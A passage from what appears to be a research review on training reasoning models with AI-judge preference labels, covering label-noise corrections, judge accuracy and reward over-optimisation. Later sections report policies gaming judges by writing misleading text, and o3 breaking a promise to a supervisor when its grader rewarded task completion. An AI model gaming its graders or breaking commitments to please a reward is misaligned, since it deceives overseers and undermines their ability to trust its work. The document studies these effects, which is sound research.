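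(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] + ε[(1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L₊ = (1 − 2ε)L₊

The L₋ terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L₊.

Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the gradient weight of every pair, without identifying which labels are wrong. For a flip rate ε of 0.2, this adds 0.333. At a margin of 0.5, the weight of a correctly labelled pair rises from 0.378 to 0.711, and that of a mislabelled pair rises from 0.622 to 0.956. The average weight towards the correct ranking is then 0.8 × 0.711 − 0.2 × 0.956, or about 0.378, the same as with clean labels. But individual updates are larger in both directions, so training is noisier.

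The method also requires a value for the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.05 to 0.2 as a typical range, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing a value by cross-validation. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, the average loss is the same as for ordinary DPO with a flip rate of 0.125. If the developer assumes 0.3, the method overcorrects, and the first update is 1.5 times as large as with clean labels. A developer who took the rate from a benchmark of inserted errors could misjudge it by much more.

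Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. Reviews from the DPO-trained model had an average reward of 0.88, against 0.99 for both robust DPO and DPO with clean labels. Writing positive reviews is a very easy task for preference training, though. On the general instructions used by Luo and colleagues, robust DPO was given the true flip rate but made up only part of the drop in performance from flipped labels.

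Label smoothing, an older remedy, gives each label a weight of 1 − ε and its reverse a weight of ε. This makes training more conservative but doesn't correct for the flipped labels. The flips have already multiplied the first update by 1 − 2ε, and smoothing multiplies it by the same factor again, which leaves it at 36% of its size with correct labels when ε is 0.2. In the test by Luo and colleagues, label smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate.

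### Weighting uncertain pairs

Another approach is to give doubtful pairs less influence. TUR-DPO breaks each trace into a small graph of claims and the links that support them. It extracts this graph several times with slightly different prompts or sampling settings. Uncertainty is high if the graphs disagree or if a separate model is unsure whether the claims are true. The pair's average uncertainty, ū, determines its weight:

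w = 1.2 / (1 + ū), limited to between 0.05 and 1

A pair with an uncertainty of 0.2 keeps its full weight, while one with an uncertainty of 1.4 gets half. TUR-DPO also adds a term to the DPO margin based on the quality of the two graphs. This term penalises circular arguments, unsupported claims and contradictions.

The weight depends on the traces, not on which one the judge chose, so randomly flipping a label doesn't change it. Weighting alone therefore can't distinguish the flipped pairs from the rest in the GSM8K experiment, and it is unclear why TUR-DPO was more robust than DPO. With unflipped labels, most of TUR-DPO's advantage seems to come from combining the weights with the quality term. The weights alone raised accuracy only from 58.7% to 58.9%, while the full method reached 62.8%.

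Weighting makes more sense for a judge's own mistakes, which are probably more common on pairs that are hard to assess. But it has the same drawback as discarding near-ties. Abas and colleagues also warn that weights related to the chance of a wrong label can bias training. They advise against calculating the weights from the policy being trained, because training could then reinforce the policy's existing preferences.

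### Guessing which labels are wrong

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, do use the policy being trained, with some safeguards. Their method, posterior label correction, treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie. It works as follows:

1. Train with ordinary DPO for a short warm-up, 7% of training in the main experiments.
2. For each pair, calculate how far the policy's margin is above or below the recent average, in standard deviations. Call this z.
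3. Turn z into three weights that add up to 1. A high z favours "correct", a low z favours "reversed" and a z near zero favours "tie".
4. Use those weights to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the labels swapped, and a loss that discourages any large margin.
5. Blend the result with ordinary DPO, relying more on the correction when one of the three weights clearly dominates.

With the main settings, if the three possibilities start out equally likely, a pair with z = −1 gets weights of about 0.02 for "correct", 0.91 for "reversed" and 0.06 for "tie". About three-quarters of the pair's final loss then comes from the correction.

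Because z is relative to the average margin, the method can treat a label as probably reversed even when the policy prefers the chosen trace. For example, if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a z of −1.

Luo and colleagues compared posterior label correction with several alternatives, including their own RW-DPO, which keeps full weight on every pair whose label matches the policy's ranking and reduces the weight of pairs whose label clearly conflicts with it. The figures are win rates against DPO trained on clean labels.

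| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both beat DPO trained on clean labels, even when 30% of their own labels were flipped. In that setting, 30% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on the flipped pairs, the share expected if it were spread at random, so PLC-DPO evidently didn't succeed by finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO put 51% of its correction on those pairs, but the two methods performed about equally well. PLC-DPO also had about the same advantage when no labels were flipped, so part of its benefit may come from restraining large margins in general.

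Cho, Ahn and Yun report better detection in one of their own tests. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher "reversed" weight than an unflipped one 73.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they flipped hard pairs instead, the figure was 49.3%. The second result is more worrying for AI feedback, because a judge is most likely to be wrong on hard pairs.

Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. Luo and colleagues show that even if the true margin m were known and flips were as common as correct labels, the best possible guess about whether a label had been flipped would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 38% for a margin of 0.5 and 12% for a margin of 2. Labels on close comparisons are therefore the hardest to correct.

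### Which corrections help against systematic errors?

Robust DPO doesn't help with the length-biased judge in the table above, and may make things worse. The overall flip rate is 0.2, so robust DPO multiplies every first update by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Pairs whose worse trace is longer then push the policy in the wrong direction about 1.67 times as strongly.

A simulation by Luo and colleagues shows the same limitation. They flipped labels according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, and measured the angle between the learned preference direction and the true one. The average error was about 9° with clean labels. With flipped labels, it was about 34° for both DPO and robust DPO, 33° for PLC-DPO and 32° for RW-DPO. Correcting for an overall flip rate can restore the strength of a preference without fixing its direction.

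Posterior label correction also can't fix a judge's bias towards longer traces if the policy has learned the same bias, because the policy will agree with the biased labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that the policy's margin may mislead the method when the policy and the reference policy share systematic errors. Uncertainty weighting could help if the biased labels fall on traces with unstable or doubtful reasoning, but it won't help much when a long, fluent trace looks sound to both the judge and the model that checks its claims.

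The most encouraging result comes from Cho, Kim and Kim's method, GAPO, which was the most accurate in their test with length-based flips. Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO once the flip rate reached 20%. GAPO makes a small change to the policy that lowers the average margin, measures how far each pair's margin falls, and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. This reduces the influence of suspect pairs but doesn't reverse their labels, and the test covered only one bias in one small model.

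A more dependable correction needs information from outside the judge and the policy. *DeDPO* (2026) argues this for image generation, where a vision-language model's preferences differed systematically from people's. It uses a set of human labels to correct a much larger set of AI labels.

Even a small human-labelled sample can expose a suspected bias. In 100 random pairs from the example above, the worse trace would be longer in about 20. A judge with random errors would mislabel about four of those 20, while the length-biased judge would mislabel all of them. This check works only if someone already suspects the bias, and the overall accuracy of 80% doesn't show which bias to look for.

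## Does a more accurate judge produce a better reasoner?

A more accurate judge can produce a better reasoner, but accuracy alone doesn't determine the result. In the most direct test with DPO, policies improved more when a more accurate judge had labelled their traces. In other experiments, however, reward models with quite different accuracies produced similar policies, training on pairs with the wrong answer marked as preferred still helped, and training on correctly labelled pairs did harm.

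### Seven judges and two policies

The clearest evidence that a more accurate judge produces a better reasoner comes from Zhou and colleagues, who developed the Libra judges. They started with two policies, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both small models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each policy wrote four solutions to every training problem, and seven judges marked the solutions right or wrong without an answer key. For each judge, the researchers paired solutions it had accepted with ones it had rejected, then trained each policy on those pairs with DPO.

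Among the seven judges, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model, was right 55.1% of the time on Libra Bench, and Libra-RM-32B-MATH was right 81.7% of the time. More accurate judges consistently led to better policies, and Libra-RM-32B-MATH produced the best ones.

| Policy | Test | Before DPO | After DPO with the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 55.5% | 57.7% |
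| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 39.2% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 30.7% | 35.4% |

Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, so luck on individual attempts matters little. But each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.1 points means solving about 1.2 more of them.

Libra Bench measures accuracy in grading single solutions without the hidden reasoning, which differs from accuracy in ranking pairs, but a rough calculation can relate the two. Suppose half of the solutions are right and the judge's mistakes are independent. Libra-RM-32B-MATH accepts 88.9% of right solutions and rejects 74.7% of wrong ones. For this judge and one that grades both kinds correctly 55.1% of the time, the pairs would break down as follows.

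| Chosen and rejected solutions | Libra-RM-32B-MATH | Judge with 55.1% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right over wrong | 68% | 30% |
| Both right | 10% | 25% |
| Both wrong | 19% | 25% |
| Wrong over right | 3% | 20% |

Libra would reverse about 4% of the pairs whose answers differ, and the weaker judge about 40%. If those reversals were random, the first DPO update on these pairs would be 92% of its full size with Libra's labels and 20% with the weaker judge's. Under that assumption, we would expect a large difference between the resulting policies.

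The experiment doesn't isolate accuracy, though, because the judges could also differ in how many pairs they produced and which problems those pairs covered. A judge that accepts two of a policy's four solutions supplies two pairs, but it supplies only one if it accepts three and none if it accepts all four. A judge that recognises right answers only on easy problems would leave the policy with less to learn from, even if all its pairs were correct.

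### Better reward models, similar policies

*RewardBench 2* tested 17 reward models by using each to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a general-purpose model, and averaging the trained model's scores on nine tasks. The training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online form of reinforcement learning in which the reward model scores new responses as the policy writes them.

The policy scored 54.1 before training. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to train worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO on the same preference data (60.3). On most of this benchmark, the reward model must pick one good response out of four, so even 49.8 is well above the 25% expected from guessing. The result suggests that, after a certain point, making the reward model more accurate can stop improving the policy.

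The researchers also reported the best checkpoint for each reward model across several training settings. That is reasonable for finding the best policy a reward model can produce, but it may hide differences in how reliably each reward model works. The nine tasks also cover general abilities, so a plateau in the average could hide differences in reasoning.

A high-scoring reward model could do worse than a lower-scoring one if it was a poor match for the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or was trained on a different kind of prompt. Changing the penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't remove the problem. The researchers advise developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's training recipe rather than use the model itself.

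Accuracy was a much better predictor when the policy stayed fixed. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses per prompt, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. These models varied widely in ability, which tends to raise a correlation. Choosing a response is also easier than guiding training, because the policy doesn't change in response to the scores.

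*Personalized RewardBench* reports a more extreme mismatch. It used six scalar reward models to train a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to give answers suited to individual users. A larger model then scored the answers from 0 to 1. The figures below are averages over three subject areas.

| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.333 |
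| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 |

The least accurate reward model trained the second-best policy, and training with two others lowered the policy's score below its initial 0.136. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy score was 0.37, but with six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Excluding InternLM2-1.8B raises the correlation to 0.9. Six models are too few to show whether accuracy predicts policy quality.

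Training also included no penalty for moving away from the original policy, which may have let the policy exploit errors in the reward models. The policy trained with InternLM2-20B scored 0.214 on lifestyle questions but less than 0.01 on the other two subjects, which looks like a collapse. However, unstable training doesn't fully explain the results, because InternLM2-1.8B also came second when the reward models only chose among 16 finished answers.

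### Which accuracy?

If a more accurate reward model does not appear to produce a better reasoner, the benchmark used to measure accuracy may be at fault. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% on RewardBench, while the 8-billion-parameter reward model introduced in *PaTaRM* scored 84.3%. On RM-Bench, which compares plain correct answers with more elaborate wrong ones, the PaTaRM model led by 78.7% to 70.1%. *PaTaRM* used both models to train policies on mathematics, along with a rule that rewarded correct answers.

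| Reward during training | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 90.0% | 89.8% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Skywork | 93.6% | 93.7% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| Rule | 95.0% | 90.6% | 76.4% | 78.4% |
| PaTaRM | 95.2% | 94.3% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

PaTaRM trained better policies than Skywork in all four cases, which matches the two models' ranking on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. Skywork's lower score on RM-Bench is probably more informative, because RewardBench's mathematics pairs contain formatting giveaways and Skywork's training data may overlap with RewardBench. Some of the gaps between the policies are small, particularly for the larger policy, but the result is still a reason not to treat accuracy as a single property of a judge.

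It is also odd that PaTaRM beat the rule, which had access to the right answers. The rule may have rejected correct answers that were in an unexpected format, or a reward with more than two values may have given the policy more to learn from.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) separates this second factor from judgment accuracy. It considers group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If a judge gives every response in the group the same score, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that group. Two judges can therefore be equally accurate but provide different amounts of useful feedback.

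### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

The strongest challenge to the importance of correct labels comes from Lee and colleagues. In one set of pairs, they deliberately labelled a wrong answer as better than a right one, and training on this set raised the policy's accuracy on mathematics. If the answer were all that mattered, every label in the set would be reversed, and training on it should have made the policy worse.

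The policy, Nemotron-8B, learned from traces generated by a 4-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% with right over wrong, the best combination, and to 71.9% with wrong over wrong, the worst. The result for wrong over right must lie between these two.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the direction of the label mattered. Suppose that training on any of these pairs has a common effect g, and that preferring the right answer adds d while preferring the wrong one subtracts d. Then:

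g + d = 73.0 − 71.1 = 1.9

g − d ≥ 71.9 − 71.1 = 0.8

Therefore d is at most 0.55 points and g is at least 1.35 points. If the effects add up in this way, most of the improvement did not depend on which answer was labelled as better.

Results on science and other technical questions were similarly close. The policy scored 57.26% after training to prefer traces with right answers over traces with wrong ones, and 56.63% after training on the reverse. It scored slightly higher with the two training sets whose rejected traces had wrong answers than with the two whose rejected traces had right answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may carry over to other subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions, but a difference of about half a point is weak support.

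Their main explanation is that the policy learns from the quality of the reasoning. This fits their finding that 5,000 pairs with large gaps in quality did about as well as the full set. Gaps in step coherence, or how well each step follows from the last, were the most consistently useful. The pairs came from a strong model, s1-32B, and a weak one, s1-3B. As few as 1,000 of them raised accuracy by up to 2 points on easier mathematics and 2.32 points on harder mathematics.

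This is useful evidence that a judge can help by finding informative pairs, even when the label is already known. But it doesn't establish that step coherence itself is the cause, because the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence overlapped by 87.1% with those selected for a coherent overall strategy. The comparison was also with the full set, not with a random 5,000 pairs. The full set may have been larger than necessary, which would explain part of the apparent efficiency.

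### The delta learning hypothesis

Lee and colleagues built on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it can already write. In that case, imitating the chosen response would hurt the policy or leave it no better, but learning to prefer it over a worse one could still help.

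Geng and colleagues illustrated this with a deliberately trivial experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response, on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Headings after training |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

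Imitation moved the policy towards the examples, while DPO moved it far past both of them along the difference between them. A small but consistent bias in a judge's labels could therefore have a large effect. For example, a policy trained to prefer slightly longer traces might learn to produce much longer ones.

The effect on general ability was much smaller. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2 and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 43.0 to 42.3. The larger model's answers weren't always better, but they were better often enough for the labels to be useful for training.

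A larger test replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, in which GPT-4o had scored responses from strong models. In the new data, the chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting policy matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks without the roughly $10,000 cost of GPT-4o's judgments. The chosen responses had to be nearly as good as the policy's own. Above that threshold, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

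The hypothesis therefore explains why a developer can sometimes manage without a judge. The direction of the labels still matters, since reversing them did harm in both experiments.

### What else could explain the gains?

Lee and colleagues' policy improved both when trained to prefer right answers and when trained to prefer wrong ones, which a difference in reasoning quality doesn't easily explain. If traces with right answers tend to have better reasoning, preferring wrong answers would mean preferring worse reasoning on average. If traces with wrong answers somehow had better reasoning, the usual preference for right answers should have done harm. Both preference sets came from the same 3,500 problems, so unless the traces selected for each were very different, something common to both probably contributed.

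One possible explanation is that DPO changes the probabilities of long traces regardless of their labels. All the traces came from another model, and training may have moved the policy away from some pattern they shared. Training also used a limit of 8,192 tokens, which could have affected how the policy handled long solutions. For example, it might have learned to finish sooner and so lost fewer answers to a length limit. Measuring the length of its solutions before and after training would help test this.

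The choice of checkpoint could also have raised all the trained policies' scores. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint shortly before training converged. If they used the test benchmarks to choose it, each trained policy had several chances to get a good score, while the original policy had one.

Some of the difference could be chance. The starting figure of 71.1% is an unweighted average of seven benchmarks, two of which have only 30 problems each. Solving one more AIME 2024 problem on every attempt would raise that average by almost half a point, so a gain of 0.8 points equals fewer than two additional AIME problems. The 1.9-point gain from right over wrong is more convincing, but repeated training runs would still help.

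### Correct labels, worse reasoning

Training on correct preferences can still make a policy worse. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For one comparison, they reproduced a recipe from the Kimi-1.5 model, in which the chosen trace is the shortest one with the right answer. The rejected trace is either wrong and longer, or right and at least 1.5 times as long. A judge asked for correct and concise reasoning would have given the same labels.

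DPO on these pairs shortened the policy's solutions but also made them less accurate. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen trace fixed the drop in accuracy, with the same pairs.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Average tokens | MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 54.8% | 7,346 | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| DPO | 51.3% | 6,144 | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| DPO with the added term | 55.8% | 6,077 | 92.8% | 2,373 |

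The token counts cover only correct solutions. The last two rows use the same labels, so the labels can't explain the difference between them. Ordinary DPO also hurt performance outside mathematics, lowering accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 31.3% to 17.0%.

Pan and colleagues explain the damage by the way the two traces share text. Let g₊ and g₋ be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make the chosen and rejected traces more likely. A small DPO update moves along g₊ − g₋, which changes their log-probabilities in proportion to:

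chosen trace: |g₊|² − g₊·g₋

rejected trace: g₊·g₋ − |g₋|²

The term g₊·g₋ is large when the traces are similar. Suppose |g₊|² is 1, |g₋|² is 4 and g₊·g₋ is 1.5. The log-probability of the chosen trace changes by −0.5 and that of the rejected trace by −2.5. The margin between them grows, as DPO requires, but both traces become less likely. If the added term doubles the weight on g₊, the changes become +0.5 and −1, so the chosen trace becomes more likely.

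Pan and colleagues tracked 1,000 pairs during DPO. Both traces became less likely in 75.4% of the pairs and more likely in 21.2%. Only 3.4% changed as intended, with the chosen trace becoming more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The policy also learned an unwanted habit of using more steps. On AIME 2024, its correct solutions used fewer tokens, but their average number of steps rose from 253 to 306. The shortest trace often has many terse steps, and the shortest correct trace also had the fewest steps in only about a third of the training problems. Even a judge that applied its criterion perfectly could teach this habit, because the criterion was too narrow.

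### Why the results differ

The experiments varied different things, and few of them varied only the accuracy of the labels.

| Experiment | Training | What changed between runs | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | DPO | The judge, and with it the set of pairs | More accurate judges trained better policies |
| *RewardBench 2* | PPO | The reward model, its starting model and its data | Little difference above a moderate score |
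| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | The reward model | No clear relationship with accuracy |
| Lee and colleagues | DPO | Which answers were right | Small gains in all four cases |
| Geng and colleagues | DPO | The direction of the preference | Small gain one way, small loss the other |
| Pan and colleagues | DPO | The loss, with the pairs unchanged | A loss of accuracy became a gain |

The type of pair probably explains part of the disagreement. When a strong model writes one trace and a weaker model writes the other, the developer has a good guess about which is better, so a more accurate judge may add little. When one policy writes both, the developer can't base that guess on which model wrote each trace. Judge accuracy had its clearest benefit in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which used pairs of this second kind.

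A larger quality gap between two traces makes them easier to rank correctly, but training on such pairs doesn't improve every ability equally. Lee and colleagues kept s1-3B as the source of rejected traces and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. The average gap in step coherence, scored from 1 to 5, grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Performance on science and coding rose steadily, but mathematics barely changed. The policy was already good at mathematics, so it may have had little left to learn there from better training pairs.

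A policy can also be too weak to benefit from a more accurate reward. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained two small policies with reinforcement learning, using either a judge's verdicts or the true labels as the reward. True labels raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), while the judge's verdicts left it about the same. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no detectable gain with either. An experiment on the smaller policy alone could have suggested that accurate labels don't matter, when that policy was unable to benefit from them in 150 training steps.

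In online training, a policy can also learn to produce more solutions that the judge wrongly accepts, whereas in DPO a wrong judgment affects the pairs that contain it. A judge's accuracy at the start of online training may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy later. In one example, the judge accepted a fluent solution in which the 1.5-billion-parameter policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

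Different judges can also produce similar policies because they give much the same feedback. *DRT* (2026), which studies reasoning about images and video, reports final averages of 66.7 to 67.5 with four different judges. But all the judges had a reference trace to compare with, and the rewards from two other model families correlated at about 0.94 with those from the original Qwen judge. The result shows that developers can sometimes swap one capable judge for another, but not what would happen with a much less accurate one.

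### The experiment that would decide

A decisive test would use one policy and one pool of trace pairs, and vary only the accuracy of the labels. Two existing experiments come close. Abas and colleagues held the pool fixed and randomly flipped the labels on GSM8K pairs, but these flips didn't reproduce the mistakes of real judges.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares real judges by using them to train the same policy online, with an answer key and random rewards as controls. After training with the researchers' own judge, the policy solved 31 MATH-500 problems it had previously failed and failed 15 it had previously solved. The corresponding numbers were 32 and 12 with the answer key, and 25 and 22 with random rewards. Informative rewards therefore clearly did more than training alone. But the policy trained with the researchers' judge beat one trained with a rival judge by only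 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1). Because they ran training only once for each judge, the researchers make no claim about which one trains a better policy.

To test this for DPO, researchers could sample pairs of traces from the policy and use an answer key and expert review to establish which trace in each pair is better. Several judges of different accuracy would then label every pair, with no ties. For each judge, the researchers would also create a second set of labels with the same number of errors, placed at random. Comparing policies trained on different judges' labels would show the effect of accuracy. Comparing each of these policies with one trained on the matching random-error set would show whether the pattern of errors also matters.

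The test would also need pairs with random labels and pairs with every label reversed. If the policy improved about equally with every set of labels, the gains would come from the training procedure or the traces. If accuracy matters as the theory predicts, performance should fall as the share of wrong labels rises, reach roughly its level before training when half are wrong, and drop below that level when all are wrong.

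The researchers would have to keep the loss and the number of updates the same, and choose checkpoints using problems outside the test set. They should repeat the procedure with an added term for the chosen trace, since ordinary DPO can do harm even with perfect labels. They would also need several training runs and far more than 30 test problems. If differences between problems account for most of the uncertainty, halving the width of the interval in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* would take about 2,000 problems instead of 500.

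The test should have a separate part for pairs in which both traces reach the right answer, because an answer checker can't label them. Experts would also have to grade the trained policy's reasoning, because the policy could learn to reason better without getting more final answers right.

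## Why does judge accuracy matter for alignment?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Judge accuracy matters for alignment because the judge's preferences help to determine what the policy learns to do. The argument has four steps:

1. With AI feedback, a judge takes the place of a person who would have read the traces.
2. Training moves the policy towards the traces that the judge prefers.
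3. If the judge keeps making the same kind of mistake, training rewards that mistake as though it were a merit.
4. An answer checker can catch some of these mistakes. Where there is none, training may contain nothing to correct them.

Suppose a judge tends to overlook vouchers. It compares two solutions to Maya's problem and prefers the one that leaves out the voucher and ends at £9. DPO then makes the policy more likely to ignore vouchers. An answer checker would expose this error, but a judge of treatment plans might overlook a drug interaction just as consistently, and there would be no answer key to reveal it. Such errors matter even more when the judge compares responses for harmlessness, as in Constitutional AI.

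### Why accuracy on fixed pairs can overstate safety

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, but training changes the traces the policy writes. Training also favours traces the judge overrates, so a judging error that is rare in the test set can become common.

For example, suppose 1% of a policy's traces have a flaw that makes the judge rank them above every trace without it. If the judge ranks all other pairs correctly, it will be wrong on only about 2% of random pairs. But if it picks its top-ranked trace from 16, it will choose a flawed one 15% of the time, and with 100 traces this rises to 63%. Training can raise these rates further by making the flawed traces more common.

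Researchers call this effect reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by having a large reward model stand in for human judgment. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, then trained policies against the smaller models. As training continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed this formula:

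R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, R peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Random errors alone needn't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing traces with higher scores still improves quality on average. If the variance of quality is four times that of the errors, each extra point of score brings an average of 0.8 points of quality. The fall therefore means that the errors broke these assumptions, for example because the reward model consistently favoured some kind of bad response.

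Adding more labels improves results slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 11%. The paper's theory covers labels that are correct or randomly noisy, so extra labels from a judge that makes consistent errors could help even less.

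Recent judges have the same problem despite high accuracy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two pairwise judges on labels from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model that served as the standard. The judge that answered immediately matched the standard on 90.0% of fixed pairs, and the one that reasoned first matched it on 94.8%.

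The policy trained by reinforcement learning against the first judge scored well with that judge but badly with gpt-oss-120b. The policy trained against the second scored well with both, but largely by writing text that misled judges about the quality of its responses. It also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where this 8-billion-parameter policy scored about as well as o3, a much stronger model. The tasks were general requests rather than reasoning problems, but developers have no answer checker for tasks of this kind.

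The same researchers also tested judges that score one response at a time. On a fixed test, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used grading rubrics but didn't reason had an agreement of 0.897 with the standard, where 1 is perfect. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 0.893. Although these results were nearly equal, the standard gave low scores to policies trained with the first judge and high scores to those trained with the second.

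Policies can exploit rewards for reasoning traces too. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy against process reward models until its rewards were close to the maximum, but it solved less than 4% of the competition problems. A policy that small could probably solve few of them before training, so the result shows that the reward stopped tracking correctness, not that training destroyed an existing ability. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues describes milder cases, in which policies earned more reward without getting more answers right, either by adding correct but unnecessary steps or by writing very few steps.

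DPO avoids part of the problem because its pairs are fixed. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation with DPO and two similar methods, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), performance under such methods often rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. Repeated rounds of DPO also give the policy more chances to exploit the judge, because each round uses new traces.

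### When a policy sides with its grader

Training could reinforce habits that exploit a judge's mistakes, even if the policy has no representation of the judge. The policy could also learn to infer what the judge rewards and do that, even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this second tendency reward-seeking and tests whether it grows during reinforcement learning.

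One experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Two copies of each version were fine-tuned on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described company leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards completing tasks. For the other, they described leaders who want tasks completed and a grader that rewards honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task.

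| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a similar pattern for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, while their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

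This experiment used reinforcement learning, not DPO, so it doesn't show that training on a judge's pairwise labels has the same effect. If such training does have that effect, a policy might repeat a judge's mistake even when it could recognise the mistake. A more accurate judge would reduce that problem, but Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader might not be enough. A policy that behaves well because of the grader may behave differently when it thinks no grader is present.

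### More right answers, fewer flagged errors

DPO can make a policy better at solving problems but worse at recognising its own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write several solutions to each of 2,000 GSM8K problems and used the known answers to pair correct traces with incorrect ones. They trained the model on these "forward" pairs with DPO, then had it solve 350 test problems and say whether each of its answers was right. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

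| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 47 |
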